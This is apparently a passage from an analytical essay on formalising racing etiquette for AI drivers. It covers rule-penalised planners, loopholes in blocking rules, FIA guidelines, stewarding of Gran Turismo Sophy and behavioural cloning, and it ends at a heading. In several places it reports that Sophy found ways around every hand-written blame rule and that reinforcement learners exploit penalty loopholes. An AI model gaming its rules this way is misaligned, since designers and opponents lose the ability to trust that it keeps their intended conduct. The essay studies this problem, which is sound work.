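The lower level turns a sequence of intentions into trajectories for both cars over 6 seconds, in steps of 0.4 seconds. Each car tries to stay on its intended line and close to its top speed, and the centres of the cars must stay more than 1.8 m apart. The planner holds one car's trajectory fixed, finds the best response for the other, then swaps them and repeats until neither trajectory changes. The result approximates a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which neither car can do better by changing only its own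 trajectory, given that each restricts where the other can go.

The planner then checks the finished trajectories against the rules and scores them. The defender's payoff is

$$u^D = 1.1\,\text{prog}^D - \text{prog}^A - 15\,\text{SPS},$$

where prog is a car's progress along the track and SPS is 1 if the defender broke a rule in force and 0 if it didn't. Fair play therefore has a price here as well, as it did in Sophy's training. In the races that Huang and colleagues illustrate, the attacker's top speed is 12 m/s and the defender's is 10 m/s, so in 6 seconds blocking can cost the attacker about 12 m of progress at most. If progress is in metres, a penalty of 15 always outweighs that. Over 10 seconds the attacker could lose 20 m, and a defender planning that far ahead might find it worthwhile to break the rule.

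### What happened when drivers kept or ignored the rules

Huang and colleagues simulated a straight and a corner, with 50 random starting positions for each. A driver who "knows" a rule plans assuming that the defender loses points for breaking it. To simulate an attacker who knows the rules and a defender who doesn't, they solved the game with penalties, fixed the attacker's strategy, and let the defender choose its best response without penalties. They reversed the procedure for a defender who knows the rules and an attacker who doesn't.

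In the results for the straight, a positive lead means the attacker finished ahead on average, and the violation rate is the share of frames in which the defender broke the rule.

| Who knows the rule | One-motion: attacker's lead | One-motion: violations | Enough-space: attacker's lead | Enough-space: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.10 m | 4% | −2.10 m | 16% |
| Both | 4.27 m | 0% | 1.46 m | 0% |
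| Attacker only | −2.10 m | 94% | −2.10 m | 36% |
| Defender only | −2.10 m | 0% | −0.52 m | 0% |

Under the one-motion rule, the faster car got past only when both drivers knew the rule. The defender blocked once, the attacker switched sides, and the defender stayed where it was because the penalty for a second block was too high. If only the defender knew the rule, the attacker assumed that any attempt would fail and stayed behind. The enough-space rule sometimes helped an attacker that didn't know it, because the attacker could benefit by staying in its lane near the edge. The pattern was the same in the corner, but the leads were smaller. When both drivers knew both rules, the attacker led by 4.78 m on the straight and 3.20 m in the corner.

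Violation rates depend on the opponent as well as the driver. When neither driver knew the one-motion rule, the defender rarely broke it on the straight, but only because the attacker gave up after the first block. The same defender broke it in 94 per cent of frames against an attacker who kept trying. Ranking agents by violations alone therefore rewards those whose opponents have stopped challenging them.

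The zeros in the table show that the planner complied with the formula Huang and colleagues put into its payoff. They don't show that the driving was sporting, because the researchers asked no stewards or drivers to judge the races. The setting was also simple, with two cars at about 40 km/h on a track barely three cars wide. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their search scales poorly. Ten rounds instead of three would raise the number of sequences from 64 to over a million.

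### A rule that penalises the wrong driver

Suppose the cars are 2 m wide, the track is 10 m wide, and the defender stays 5 m ahead throughout. Sideways positions are in metres from the centre line, with positive numbers to the left. In the first race, the defender swerves across twice to cover the attacker. In the second, the defender drives in a straight line while the attacker weaves behind it.

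| Moment | Race 1: defender | Race 1: attacker | Race 1: Block | Race 2: defender | Race 2: attacker | Race 2: Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_1$ | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| $\tau_2$ | +1.5 | +1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| $\tau_3$ | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| $\tau_4$ | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

At $\tau_1$ and $\tau_3$ the cars are 3 m apart sideways, more than a car's width, so the path is clear. At $\tau_2$ and $\tau_4$ they are in line. Both races produce the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and both defenders violate the one-motion rule, although the defender in the second race never turned the wheel. Block depends only on the cars' relative positions, so it has the same value whether the defender moves in front of the attacker or the attacker moves in behind the defender.

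The rule also misses the worst offenders. If a defender copies the attacker's moves so closely that the cars are never more than 2 m apart sideways, Block stays at 1. The sequence never contains a 0, so the defender can weave down the entire straight without breaking the rule. Because Block has no distance limit, a defender can also break either rule against a car 100 m behind.

### Possible repairs

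The simplest repair is to count a violation only if the defender's own sideways position also changes by at least some margin $m$ between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and again between $\tau_3$ and $\tau_4$. With $m$ at 1 m, the swerving defender in the example still violates the rule and the straight-driving one does not. The change takes almost no extra computation because the planner already checks finished trajectories. However, somebody has to choose the threshold, and an agent can stay just below it. The threshold also causes trouble on bends, where the fastest line crosses from one side of the track to the other and a defender who merely follows it will move by more than 1 m. The repair also doesn't address the defender who copies every move.

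A rule against weaving can count the defender's own moves, whatever the attacker does. *Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing* (Thakkar, Samyal et al., 2022) divides the track into lanes and allows each car at most $L$ lane changes on any one straight. It also requires a larger safety distance from a car directly ahead, which makes the follower responsible for avoiding a collision. A car that stays in its lane can't break the lane rule, however much its rival weaves. But the rule doesn't limit weaving within a lane. A car that straddles a boundary may also use up its allowance with movements of a few centimetres, and the rule counts lane changes even when no other car is close enough to be blocked.

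Thakkar and colleagues tested their rules with simulated karts, racing each pair of controllers 50 times on each of two tracks. Their best controller won about 90 per cent of its 400 races, and only a cautiously tuned rival, which often conceded close battles, had a better safety score. Another version used the same rule-following planner but made many more illegal lane changes, so putting a rule in an agent's planner doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep it. In this version, the planner updated once a second while the steering updated 50 times a second, so the kart sometimes swerved to catch up with a new plan.

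A third repair sets the defender's duties at the moment the attacker arrives. Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues (2025) wrote a right-of-way rule of this kind, inspired by driverless competitions, in *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing*. The attacker gains the right of way if it comes within two car lengths while offset sideways by at least half a car's width. From then on, the defender must leave one and a half car widths on that side, or as much room as there was when the attacker arrived, if that was less. On a straight of constant width, a defender that keeps driving straight always complies, because the room beside it never shrinks. The two-car-length limit also removes the problem of distant cars.

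This repair fails in a different case. In the equations, the attacker's position on arrival determines which side the defender must leave open. An attacker that arrives directly behind the defender, as a driver using its slipstream would, has no right of way on either side until it drops back and approaches again, and the defender may weave in front of it until then. A combined rule could limit the defender's changes of direction whenever an attacker is close, and protect the attacker's space once it is alongside. Such a rule is feasible, but it needs several more thresholds, each of which creates new borderline cases.

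### Formula 1's guidelines

The FIA, the world governing body of motorsport, has faced the same problem with human drivers. An FIA official recalls in FIA's *Guiding principles* that Formula 1 drivers asked the race director for written guidelines at a briefing in 2021. The first version appeared before the 2022 season, and a meeting with drivers in late 2024 led to new wording on overtaking in corners, part of it geometric. Under FIA's *Formula 1 Driving Standards Guidelines* (2025), a driver overtaking on the inside earns room if his front axle is at least alongside the other car's mirror before and at the apex, the innermost point of the corner. A driver overtaking on the outside must have his front axle ahead of the other car's at the apex.

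A program with accurate positions could check both conditions, but it would struggle with the rest. The overtaking car must also be under full control and must not have "dived in", and a car overtaking on the inside must have taken a line the stewards consider reasonable. The stewards then consider how the whole incident developed, including what each driver could reasonably see, know or anticipate. The FIA heads the document "These are GUIDELINES and NOT REGULATIONS". Valantine reports in *FIA tightens Driving Standards Guidelines as penalty points threshold narrowed* that the 2026 edition has new guidance on overtaking but remains advisory.

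The binding code that the guidelines quote has its own one-motion rule, which forbids more than one change of direction "to defend a position". This wording avoids the mistake in Block, because the defender who drove straight made no change of direction and the one who copied every move made several. But "to defend a position" refers to the driver's purpose, which a computer cannot read from the cars' positions. The guidelines also let a driver move to break a follower's slipstream if the follower is a safe distance behind, considering relative speeds, but they give no figure for a safe distance.

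### Passing rules for driverless cars

The Indy Autonomous Challenge, in which university teams race full-size driverless cars, avoided most of these questions by restricting the defender. In the rules for its Las Vegas event, *Autonomous Challenge @ CES*, race control assigns one car to defend and the other to attack. The defender must stay on the inner half of the track and within 5 per cent of a set speed. The attacker must keep 2 m away sideways, or 30 m behind when the cars' paths intersect. It completes a pass by opening a 30 m gap and crossing the centre line to the inside. The cars then swap roles, and the speed rises until one of them fails.

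This format tests overtaking against a defender that is not allowed to defend, so neither car has much opportunity to breach etiquette. The restrictions have since loosened. *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024), a competing team's account, describes a second season in which the defender had more freedom to choose its line and passing became harder. Indy Autonomous Challenge (2026) announced its first passing competition on a road course for 3 September 2026, at Laguna Seca in California. A rule that the defender hold a constant speed would be hard to apply there because the corners and braking zones vary so much.

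The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League holds more conventional races. Its first event, in April 2024, had a time trial, an attack-and-defend contest and a four-car final with seven laps of free racing, according to *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026). Up to six cars now race together, and *Mission Performance* (2026) describes how race control manages them with digital flags. A green flag lifts the speed limit and allows overtaking, while a yellow flag slows every car to 80 km/h after an incident. The flags determine when cars may overtake, which is much easier to encode than how they should overtake. The league also told RACER that it uses simulated races to stress-test its sporting regulations (*Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League pushing AI tech to the limits*, 2025).

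### Keeping the letter and breaking the spirit

The main objection to formal rules is that an agent can obey them all and still drive badly. For example, suppose the cars are again 2 m wide, and the attacker is at +1.5 m and closing fast. The defender swerves from −1.5 m to +1.5 m at the last moment, forcing the attacker to brake hard. The defender has blocked only once, so it satisfies the one-motion rule. The attacker's centre is 3.5 m from the edge of the track, so the enough-space rule doesn't apply. A steward could still act, because the FIA's code prohibits any "abnormal change of direction" liable to hinder another driver.

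Thakkar and colleagues describe a milder case with approval, comparing it to an expert's defensive driving. Approaching a corner, their kart moved one lane to the left and then back to the right for the inside of the turn, staying within the limit on lane changes. The kart behind had to take evasive action because the rules made it responsible for avoiding a collision. The comparison may be fair, but the kart treated the limit as a number of lane changes it was free to use.

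Loopholes in formal etiquette rules matter more when an agent searches more thoroughly. The planner in *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* chooses among only 64 sequences of coarse moves, so it has little chance of finding a loophole, whereas Sophy found one in every hand-written blame rule. Huang and colleagues suggest combining their planner with deep reinforcement learning, which would search far more thoroughly under the same formulas.

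Defenders of explicit rules reply that everyone can predict what a written rule requires. Prignoli and colleagues have direct evidence that this helps. In 100 simulated attempts on the layout of the Modena circuit, an attacker that took the defender's right-of-way duties into account completed 96 per cent of its passes, compared with 29 per cent for one that ignored those duties. The second attacker kept giving up where the racing line crosses the track, because it expected the defender to follow that line into its path. They also made only the attacker responsible for avoiding collisions, arguing that an attacker could otherwise force a defender off its line by relying on it to get out of the way, as in a late lunge.

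This benefit depends on the other driver following the rule, as the defender did in all 100 of those attempts. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, an attacker gained nothing by relying on the one-motion rule when the defender ignored it. The organiser of a driverless league can require every team to obey the same formula, but an agent that joins strangers in an online lobby can't count on them to do so.

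People can also audit explicit rules. A reader can find the error in the one-motion rule from its definition and four pairs of numbers, before any car has raced. Nobody can examine a trained policy or a steward's unwritten sense of fairness that way, and human officials aren't always consistent. Formula 1's drivers wanted written standards for similar reasons. George Russell, a director of their association, called publication of the guidelines "a useful step" towards transparency, as quoted in The Race's *All you need to know about a big F1 penalty guidelines reveal*.

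Auditing a rule can find its mistakes, but it doesn't supply the judgement the rule leaves out. Formulas work best for common cases that depend on geometry, such as whether a car was alongside at the apex. For other cases, race rule-makers still appoint someone to decide. Even at Las Vegas, where the defender could hardly defend, the Indy Autonomous Challenge left the race director to determine who was at fault in a crash.

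## Leaving the verdict to race stewards

Officials can judge an artificial driver the way they judge a human one, by reviewing each incident. On this view, a pass is fair if experienced judges who have seen the whole context call it fair, and nobody has to define a fair pass in advance.

In racing, it makes more sense to treat the stewards' verdict as the best available evidence of what was fair, which can still be mistaken. A stronger view is that the verdict settles what was fair, much as a referee's whistle settles that a soccer match is over. Stewards could then never be wrong, and a driver who complained about a bad decision would be confused. But drivers complain about stewards constantly, and their complaints seem to make sense.

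Judging a collision can require a lot of context, as one at an official live event for Gran Turismo Sport shows. *Competitors and Viewers Criticize Stewarding at FIA GT Championship's Nurburgring World Tour*, from GTPlanet, a news site for the game's players, describes the last corner of the Nations Cup final, where a driver named Latkovski ran into the back of Lopez's car and sent it into the barrier. A contact counter would record a rear-end collision. But Lopez was going unusually slowly because he was saving fuel and his tyres were two grades slower, and Igor Fraga had hit Latkovski from behind one corner earlier. On the other hand, Latkovski had been in another last-corner scuffle the day before. The stewards gave him a five-second penalty, which GTPlanet thought justified. People can disagree about whether the previous day's scuffle should have counted.

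### How people chose the policy that raced

Most of the people who judged Sophy's conduct during its development were drivers on Polyphony Digital's staff. One of *Nature*'s referees asked what the team meant by unsportsmanlike behaviour. In the *Peer Review File*, the team replies that it had some proxy measures that were "directionally indicative" of good sportsmanship and had run a few tests with very good drivers to collect their impressions, but that the criteria remained subjective. These impressions mattered, since objections from drivers and stewards had led the team not to rely on blame rules and had forced it to retrain the agent before the July event.

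Programs narrowed down thousands of saved policies before a committee and test drivers made the final choice. After each policy had driven a race against other AI agents, Wurman and colleagues kept those on the Pareto frontier for lap time, time off the track and collisions. A policy is on this frontier if no other policy is at least as good on every measure and better on one, so a slow policy could stay if it had very few collisions. The remaining policies then went through an "n-athlon", a fixed set of tests of lap speed and of situations such as the start and the slipstream pass, and the engineers combined the scores into one ranked spreadsheet.

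The committee then made its shortlist. The shortlisted policies raced each other in a tournament that used the public event's scoring and also recorded collisions, and the committee chose the ones most likely to beat the human drivers with few penalties. Finally, the test drivers judged the finalists in short races.

Programs discarded most policies before a person watched any, so the committee could choose only among candidates that did well on the counts. The first filter may have removed a policy that raced hard and touched rivals slightly more often but that stewards would have preferred.

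In training, Sophy had found a way around every hand-written blame rule. Bringing people in late also kept it from learning to get around their judgement, because the committee saw only a few candidates and its opinions never entered the reward. A bad policy could still get through if the short test races did not include the situations in which it misbehaved.

### The two events of 2021

Judges assessed Sophy in public races at Polyphony Digital's headquarters in Tokyo. Four copies of the agent raced Takuma Miyazono, Tomoaki Yamanaka, Ryota Kokubun and Shotaro Ryu on three tracks, and the last race, at Sarthe, counted double. The humans won 86–70 on 2 July, and Sophy won the rematch 104–52 on 21 October.

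Sony has published a tally of collision penalties for each event, but the tallies differ in scope. Sony AI gives the July figures for the whole event, while Wurman and colleagues give the October figures for Sarthe only.

| Event | Races covered | Sophy's four cars | The four human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2021 | All three | 2 infractions, 1 warning | 1 infraction |
| 21 October 2021 | Sarthe only | 2 penalties | 1 penalty, 2 warnings |

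The table can't show whether Sophy's etiquette improved between July and October, because the October count leaves out two races. Wurman and colleagues say only that Sarthe had the most incidents of the three races. Both sides also received smaller penalties for leaving the track at Sarthe, especially in the final chicane.

Each side received only one or two penalties, so a single different decision would change the comparison. At least one incident in October might have been judged differently. At Sarthe, the Sophy that started at the front of the grid collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off and fell to last place before recovering to win. Wurman and colleagues do not say whom the stewards blamed. Readers can look for the collision in the full footage of both events on Gran Turismo's *Race Together* page and judge it themselves. An independent panel could also judge the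 incidents without knowing which cars were Sophy's, if someone disguised the cars first.

### Whether penalties lost the July race

Sophy had one more infraction than the humans in July and lost by 16 points, but Sony's explanations of the defeat don't include the stewards' penalties. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) names three weaknesses, all at Sarthe. One Sophy car spun after switching in mid-corner between a policy for driving alone and another for driving in traffic. The agents also drove too slowly when a rival was well ahead, and one braked when Yamanaka came past on the last lap. The team's reply to the referees lists timidity around other cars, the same failure to catch distant rivals, and poor starts.

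The points support this. The humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh at Sarthe, which with double points gave them 48 to Sophy's 30. Since they won 86–70 overall, Sophy must have led 40–38 after the first two races. If the car that Yamanaka overtook had kept second place, the humans would still have won, 82–74. If it had won the race, the event would have ended 78–78. To win, Sophy needed better results from more than one car, and its best-placed car had spent nearly the whole race failing to close a gap of about a second. Sony doesn't report which races the infractions happened in or how much time was lost to them, so they may have contributed, but are unlikely to be the main cause.

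The collision penalties in Sophy's training may also explain why the July agent was timid, since the team had strengthened them a week earlier. Sony AI instead blames the training opponents, which were too slow to catch Sophy from behind, so it had little practice at being overtaken. The October agent supports this explanation, because it trained against better opponents and didn't give way, though it was still penalized for every contact. On the fourth lap at Sarthe, one Sophy car passed Yamanaka for the lead at nearly the place where he had passed Sophy in July and, in Sony's account, refused to yield when the cars were almost wheel to wheel.

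Stewards would not have penalised the July agent for braking to let Yamanaka through, because giving way is not an offence. They don't check whether a driver is trying to win, so Sony's engineers needed their own test. Before October, they added a simulated version of Yamanaka's pass to their evaluations and discarded policies that braked.

### Blocking and crowding without contact

Drivers can misbehave without touching anyone, and such cases test two claims from the peer review. A referee said that etiquette here meant only a ban on certain collisions, while the authors said that human judgement was necessary because the idea of sportsmanship is imprecise. They added, as one lesson of the project, that people will have to be involved in building any AI system that interacts closely with humans and must respect social norms.

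The referee's claim is wrong about racing. Polyphony's drivers complained in June 2021 about aggressive blocking as well as crashes. Blocking can spoil a race without contact, and so can crowding. A driver who runs wide at the exit of a corner may leave no road for a rival on the outside, who then has to slow down or hit the wall.

The claim is, however, a good description of what the team measured. The automatic filters and the ablation experiments counted collisions, and the published tallies list collisions and contact. Blocking or crowding could count against a policy only if a committee member noticed it on video or a test driver mentioned it.

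That supports the paper's claim, since people noticed a fault that none of the counts recorded. Blocking was also hard to specify as a fault. Wurman and colleagues list it among the skills Sophy learned, along with disrupting the slipstream of a following car, while the test drivers counted Sophy's blocking as a defect. Both can be right, because defending is part of racing and the drivers objected to Sophy overdoing it. Sony AI considers a defence excessive if it makes passing impossible or risks a collision, and somebody has to decide when that has happened.

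Human judges may not always be necessary. Racing's rule-makers have already turned part of the problem into geometric rules, such as limiting a defender to one change of direction. The team also struggled partly because it had too few collisions labelled with a steward's verdict. More data might have reduced the need for judges, even if the concept of sportsmanship remained just as imprecise.

The referee who had asked for plainer language accepted the revised article, which kept a shorter discussion of etiquette. Another referee, J. Christian Gerdes, went further and wrote in his second report that the results showed respect for "the etiquette needed to drive safely with humans". He had the race videos as well as the data, so this is an experienced outsider's opinion of how Sophy drove. His comment is about safe driving, though, and a driver can block a rival safely but unfairly.

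### Disputed verdicts

If sportsmanship is too imprecise to write down, experienced judges will sometimes disagree about it too. At the Nürburgring event, stewards reached opposite verdicts on two incidents that look almost identical in GTPlanet's account. In one, De Jesus made an error in his Porsche that let Mendoza's Aston Martin draw alongside on the outside. De Jesus kept to his normal line, ran Mendoza off the road into the barriers, and received a five-second penalty. In the other, Sugawara made an error in a Lamborghini, Brooks drew alongside on the inside, and Sugawara kept to his line and ran Brooks into the barriers. The stewards called this a racing incident, although it cost both drivers a place in the final.

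The only visible difference is the side of the track, which, if anything, favours Brooks. For comparison, under Formula 1's 2025 guidelines, a car overtaking on the inside has to meet less demanding conditions than one on the outside before it is entitled to room.

Brooks then went into a last-chance race, where Rubilar missed his braking point and knocked him out of a qualifying place again. Rubilar waited for Brooks to pass him and got only a warning. Hizal had made a similar mistake on the first lap and let the whole field past, yet he received a three-second penalty. One finalist told GTPlanet that there was "no semblance of consistency", and some drivers were declining to enter further events.

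The stewards may have had good reasons. They see telemetry, the data recorded from each car, which viewers and drivers can't see, and it could have revealed differences between the incidents. But the drivers couldn't check this and had no right of appeal. In real racing, by contrast, GT World Challenge Europe's *Stewards’ Decision* (2026), issued after a July race, cites the rules that a car broke by causing an avoidable collision, gives a reason for the penalty and includes a reminder that competitors may appeal certain decisions. Even so, Autosport (2025) raised the same question about consistent enforcement in endurance racing, over a penalty that nobody could protest.

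The size of a penalty can matter more than whether the stewards blame the right driver. GTPlanet had never seen them give more than five seconds, though they could give up to 99, and several victims had lost 10 to 15 seconds. A driver could therefore knock a direct rival off the road, take the largest likely penalty and still gain time on that rival. A reward-maximising agent makes the same calculation in training, so penalties that were too small would encourage it to ram rivals even if the stewards always blamed the right driver.

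According to GTPlanet's *New Online Racing Penalties Leave Gran Turismo’s Top Drivers Fuming* (2024), Polyphony Digital began taking away all of a driver's points from a round for a single incident, sometimes a very slight one, in the online qualifiers for that year's championships. Francesco Bertani was disqualified 11 days after a race in which other cars had bumped each other into his path, although everyone had carried on and the game had given no contact penalty. Nico Romero lost his points for a light tap at a hairpin. The punishments seemed to fall only on drivers with a chance of reaching the live events, while worse driving went unpunished in ordinary lobbies. Former finalists called the situation "absurd" and "a complete joke".

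A more recent case involves Miyazono, one of the men who raced Sophy. Harrison-Lord (2026), in *Gran Turismo World Series Nations Cup*, reports on this October's round in Singapore, which Miyazono won. At the final corner of the last lap, he defended the inside and Pol Urra tried to pass around the outside. Urra hit the wall and dropped to third. The stewards judged it hard racing. De Jesus had received a five-second penalty for running a car on his outside into the barriers, but he had made an error first, whereas Miyazono was defending deliberately. The stewards might also have considered how far alongside Urra was, which Harrison-Lord's short report doesn't cover.

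These disputes show that the standard changes over time, though not how often stewards disagree, because no two panels judged the same replay. In 2021, Wurman and colleagues could describe a small amount of accidental contact as acceptable. Three years later, a driver could lose a whole round for a light tap. A human driver can adjust when officials become stricter, but a trained policy keeps driving as it did when its judges approved it until somebody retrains it.

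### The Sophy that players race at home

Sophy reached ordinary players in February 2023 as a temporary feature of Gran Turismo 7, with races on four circuits. According to Sony AI, Sophy 2.0 became a permanent part of the game that November, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks. Version 2.1, in March 2025, let players set up their own races against Sophy, and 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of a paid add-on, the Power Pack.

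Nobody could judge these versions as closely as the committee judged the 2021 policies. Sophy 2.0 could drive over 300 cars on any of nine dry tyre compounds, which gives more than 24,000 combinations across nine tracks if every car can race on every track. To meet its deadlines, Sony AI ran automated tests on more than 1,000 PlayStations in parallel. A player at home has no panel of stewards to consult after a collision with Sophy.

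The people who race against Sophy have changed too. Before the release, Sony AI (2022) announced that it was testing the agent with everyone from professional racers to novices, and its chief operating officer, Michael Spranger, called racing well against this wider range of players the newest challenge. Keating's distinction between casual sport and serious competition matters here because a firm block that Yamanaka would accept in a championship might seem like bullying to a beginner.

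Expert opinion of Sophy's etiquette has been favourable, though most of it comes through Sony. After the July 2021 event, Miyazono said he had felt "a kind of friendly rivalry" with the agent, while the other drivers whom Wurman and colleagues quote talked about its speed and its lines. He raced a newer version at the 2022 World Finals and said that "as her driving etiquette improves, it's almost like driving against another human being", which implies that the etiquette had needed improvement. Sony published this remark in a press release, where criticism is unlikely to appear.

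The claims about conduct in the released versions of Sophy come from its makers. Sony AI says it trained version 2.1 to show more sportsmanship, finesse and temperament, and Polyphony Digital described 3.0 as its most authentic AI racing behaviour so far. Sony's account of the five years since 2021 includes no penalty counts or player surveys to support either description. Outside comment is about difficulty. Jalopnik's *'Gran Turismo 7' Spec IV Update Brings Back Autumn Ring Track* calls Sophy "actually extremely challenging", but a car can be hard to beat because it is fast or because it won't leave other cars room.

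According to *Gran Turismo 7 reveals huge free Spec IV update* (2026), the next version of Sophy is due in December 2026. The same update will add a family mode and a harder difficulty level for the Power Pack, so players may soon disagree even more about what counts as a fair pass.

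## Learning etiquette by copying people or from their disapproval

Stewards and test drivers judged Sophy after it had learned to race, and their opinions never became training data. If nobody can write down a game's unwritten rules, an agent should instead learn them from people as a newcomer does, by watching how others play and noticing what they object to. Some methods train an agent to copy recorded play, and others train it on sanctions, such as punishment or exclusion by other players.

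In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield observe that people take many of their group's rules for granted and mostly don't notice them. Designers therefore can't just give agents formal rules in advance, and agents will often have to learn the rules and how they work in practice.

Racing has many such rules. At the Nürburgring event, Rubilar knocked Brooks out of a qualifying place and then waited for him to pass. Sophy would never learn this from its reward function, because the passing bonus penalises it for every metre it gives back. A few thousand recorded races would probably contain many such gestures, including some that no designer would think to list.

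Sometimes the people who follow a convention can't explain it. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes Latin American groups that add a handful of ash to the pot when they prepare maize. Most participants can say only that it is their tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so helps prevent pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. Someone who copies the recipe gets the benefit without knowing the reason. This is the strongest argument for copying, since interviewing experts would not have uncovered the rule's purpose.

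### Predicting what a player would do

Behavioural cloning starts from $N$ recorded moments, each pairing what a player observed, $o_i$, with what the player did, $a_i$. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $o$. The sum is small when the policy gives high probability to the things people really did. In a game, the clone draws its actions from these probabilities.

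Most recordings of play are videos, which show the screen but not the buttons the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) worked around this for Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. They first used a small amount of play with recorded inputs to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the mouse and keyboard inputs that turned one frame into the next. Inferring past inputs is easier than predicting what a player will do, because the model can use the frames after the action as well as those before it. If the view swings left, the player moved the mouse left, whatever their intention. The team then used the model to label a huge collection of online videos with inferred inputs, and trained another model to imitate the players by predicting those inputs.

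The resulting agent used a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second and could do some things in the game without further training. With fine-tuning, it learned tasks that reinforcement learning could not learn from scratch. These gains in skill don't show how imitation-trained agents treat other players.

Video also leaves out much of what enforces etiquette, such as a private message after the race or a ban the next morning. And because people choose what to upload, a spectacular ramming may be more likely to end up online than twenty uneventful laps.

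### How often a clone misbehaves

Suppose players shove a rival in a fraction $p$ of some type of corner entry, and the clone gives shoving a probability $q$. Its average loss in that situation is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=p$. So the best possible clone shoves exactly as often as the players did. If the data contain even one shove, a clone with $q=0$ has an infinite loss. The training objective therefore penalises a clone for behaving better than the people it copies.

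For example, say 2 per cent of close corner entries in the data include a deliberate shove, and a race has 30 such entries. If each entry is independent, a faithful clone shoves at least once in

$$1-0.98^{30}\approx 45\%$$

of races. Two per cent looks like a clean dataset, but few people would want to race an opponent that rams somebody in nearly every other race.

The clone can also spread a few drivers' misconduct across many more races. Suppose that nine in ten of the human drivers never shove and the tenth shoves at 20 per cent of entries. The average is still 2 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of the human drivers' races contain a shove. If nothing in the clone's observations shows which kind of driver it is copying, it shoves at the average rate in every race, and 45 per cent of its races contain a shove. Both the humans and the clone average 0.6 shoves per race. Players could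 avoid the one dirty driver, for instance by filtering on his conduct grade, but filtering wouldn't help with the clone because every copy of it has the habit.

If the clone always takes the most common action, instead of drawing one at random according to the probabilities, it never shoves, because 98 per cent of drivers in its position didn't. This also removes rarer courtesies. For example, if a third of drivers give a place back after an accidental collision, the clone never does.

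### What the recordings leave out

A clone learns from what players did, but the data often leaves out their reasons. If the clone's observations don't include penalties, drivers serving one appear to slow down for no reason, and the clone will sometimes do the same. A clone that remembers only the last few frames has the same problem when a driver lets a rival through to make up for hitting him two corners earlier. It may learn that cars sometimes give up places at random.

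The data also don't show the consequences of a foul. At the moment a driver shoves a rival, the data look the same whether the driver is later disqualified and loses the whole round or goes unpunished.

Recordings also go out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises this problem for agents that learn norms from a fixed body of text, such as children's stories, which may reflect outdated parenting norms. An agent trained to copy Gran Turismo's 2021 races would likewise not have learned the stricter standard of 2024.

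Another limit comes from small errors that build on each other. Suppose a clone makes a mistake at each step with probability $\varepsilon$, and a mistake puts the car somewhere the recorded drivers never went. In the worst case it keeps making mistakes from then on. Over $T$ steps, it then spends about

$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

steps driving badly on average, while a clone that recovered at once would spend only $\varepsilon T$. With ten decisions a second, a ten-minute race has 6,000 steps. At one mistake per 100,000 steps, the clone that recovers drives badly for 0.06 steps per race, and the one that never recovers for 180 steps, or 18 seconds.

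Good drivers rarely arrive at a corner half a metre too close to another car, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to back out politely. But a clone trained on those recordings will need to do so often if it drifts slightly. Engineers can let the clone drive, ask people what they would have done in the situations it reaches, and add the answers to the data. This works, but it takes up the human time that copying was meant to save.

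### Choosing better examples

The simplest remedy is to copy only well-behaved players. The filter would have to cut the shove rate from 2 per cent to about 0.17 per cent to bring the share of races with a shove down from 45 to 5 per cent. The conduct grades that games already keep may not be accurate enough for this. A filter based on Gran Turismo Sport's grades would discard some drivers who were hit as well as those who hit them. It would also favour drivers who keep their distance, so an agent trained on them would see little close racing.

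A second remedy keeps all the data but tells the policy how well each player behaved. Engineers train $\pi(a\mid o,g)$, where $g$ is the player's conduct grade, and then request the top grade when the agent plays. By Bayes' rule, a policy that fits the data perfectly satisfies

$$\pi(a\mid o,g)=\pi(a\mid o)\,\frac{P(g\mid o,a)}{P(g\mid o)}.$$

This is the ordinary clone with each action weighted by how often the players who took it held that grade. Suppose top-grade drivers make half of the corner entries without a shove but only 5 per cent of those with one. Requesting the top grade then cuts the shove rate from 2 to about 0.2 per cent of corner entries, and the share of races with a shove from 45 to about 6 per cent. The agent can still learn car control from dirty drivers. However, if shoving barely affects the grade, requesting the top grade barely changes how often the agent shoves.

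The third remedy is to infer what players were trying to achieve and what they were avoiding. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites work that infers hidden constraints from demonstrations by experts who obey them. In an invented example, a driver can lunge, pass carefully or stay behind, and these are worth 3, 2 and 1 points in lap time and places. If drivers with no etiquette choose each option with probability proportional to $e^{\text{points}}$, they lunge about two thirds of the time, and the chance that ten of them in a row would not is less than one in 50,000. So if ten recorded drivers all declined to lunge, something other than points probably stopped them, and a program can add a ban on lunging to its model of the game.

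An inferred ban still applies in situations the recordings never covered, where a clone's habits may not carry over. But the inference can be wrong about why drivers avoided something. If they avoided lunging because they feared spinning, an agent with better car control has no reason to hold back. And if 2 per cent of drivers do lunge, a strict ban contradicts the data, so the program has to infer a penalty instead. Reinforcement learning will then push the agent towards any loopholes in that penalty, as it did with the blame rules that Sophy's engineers wrote by hand.

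### Learning what a group punishes

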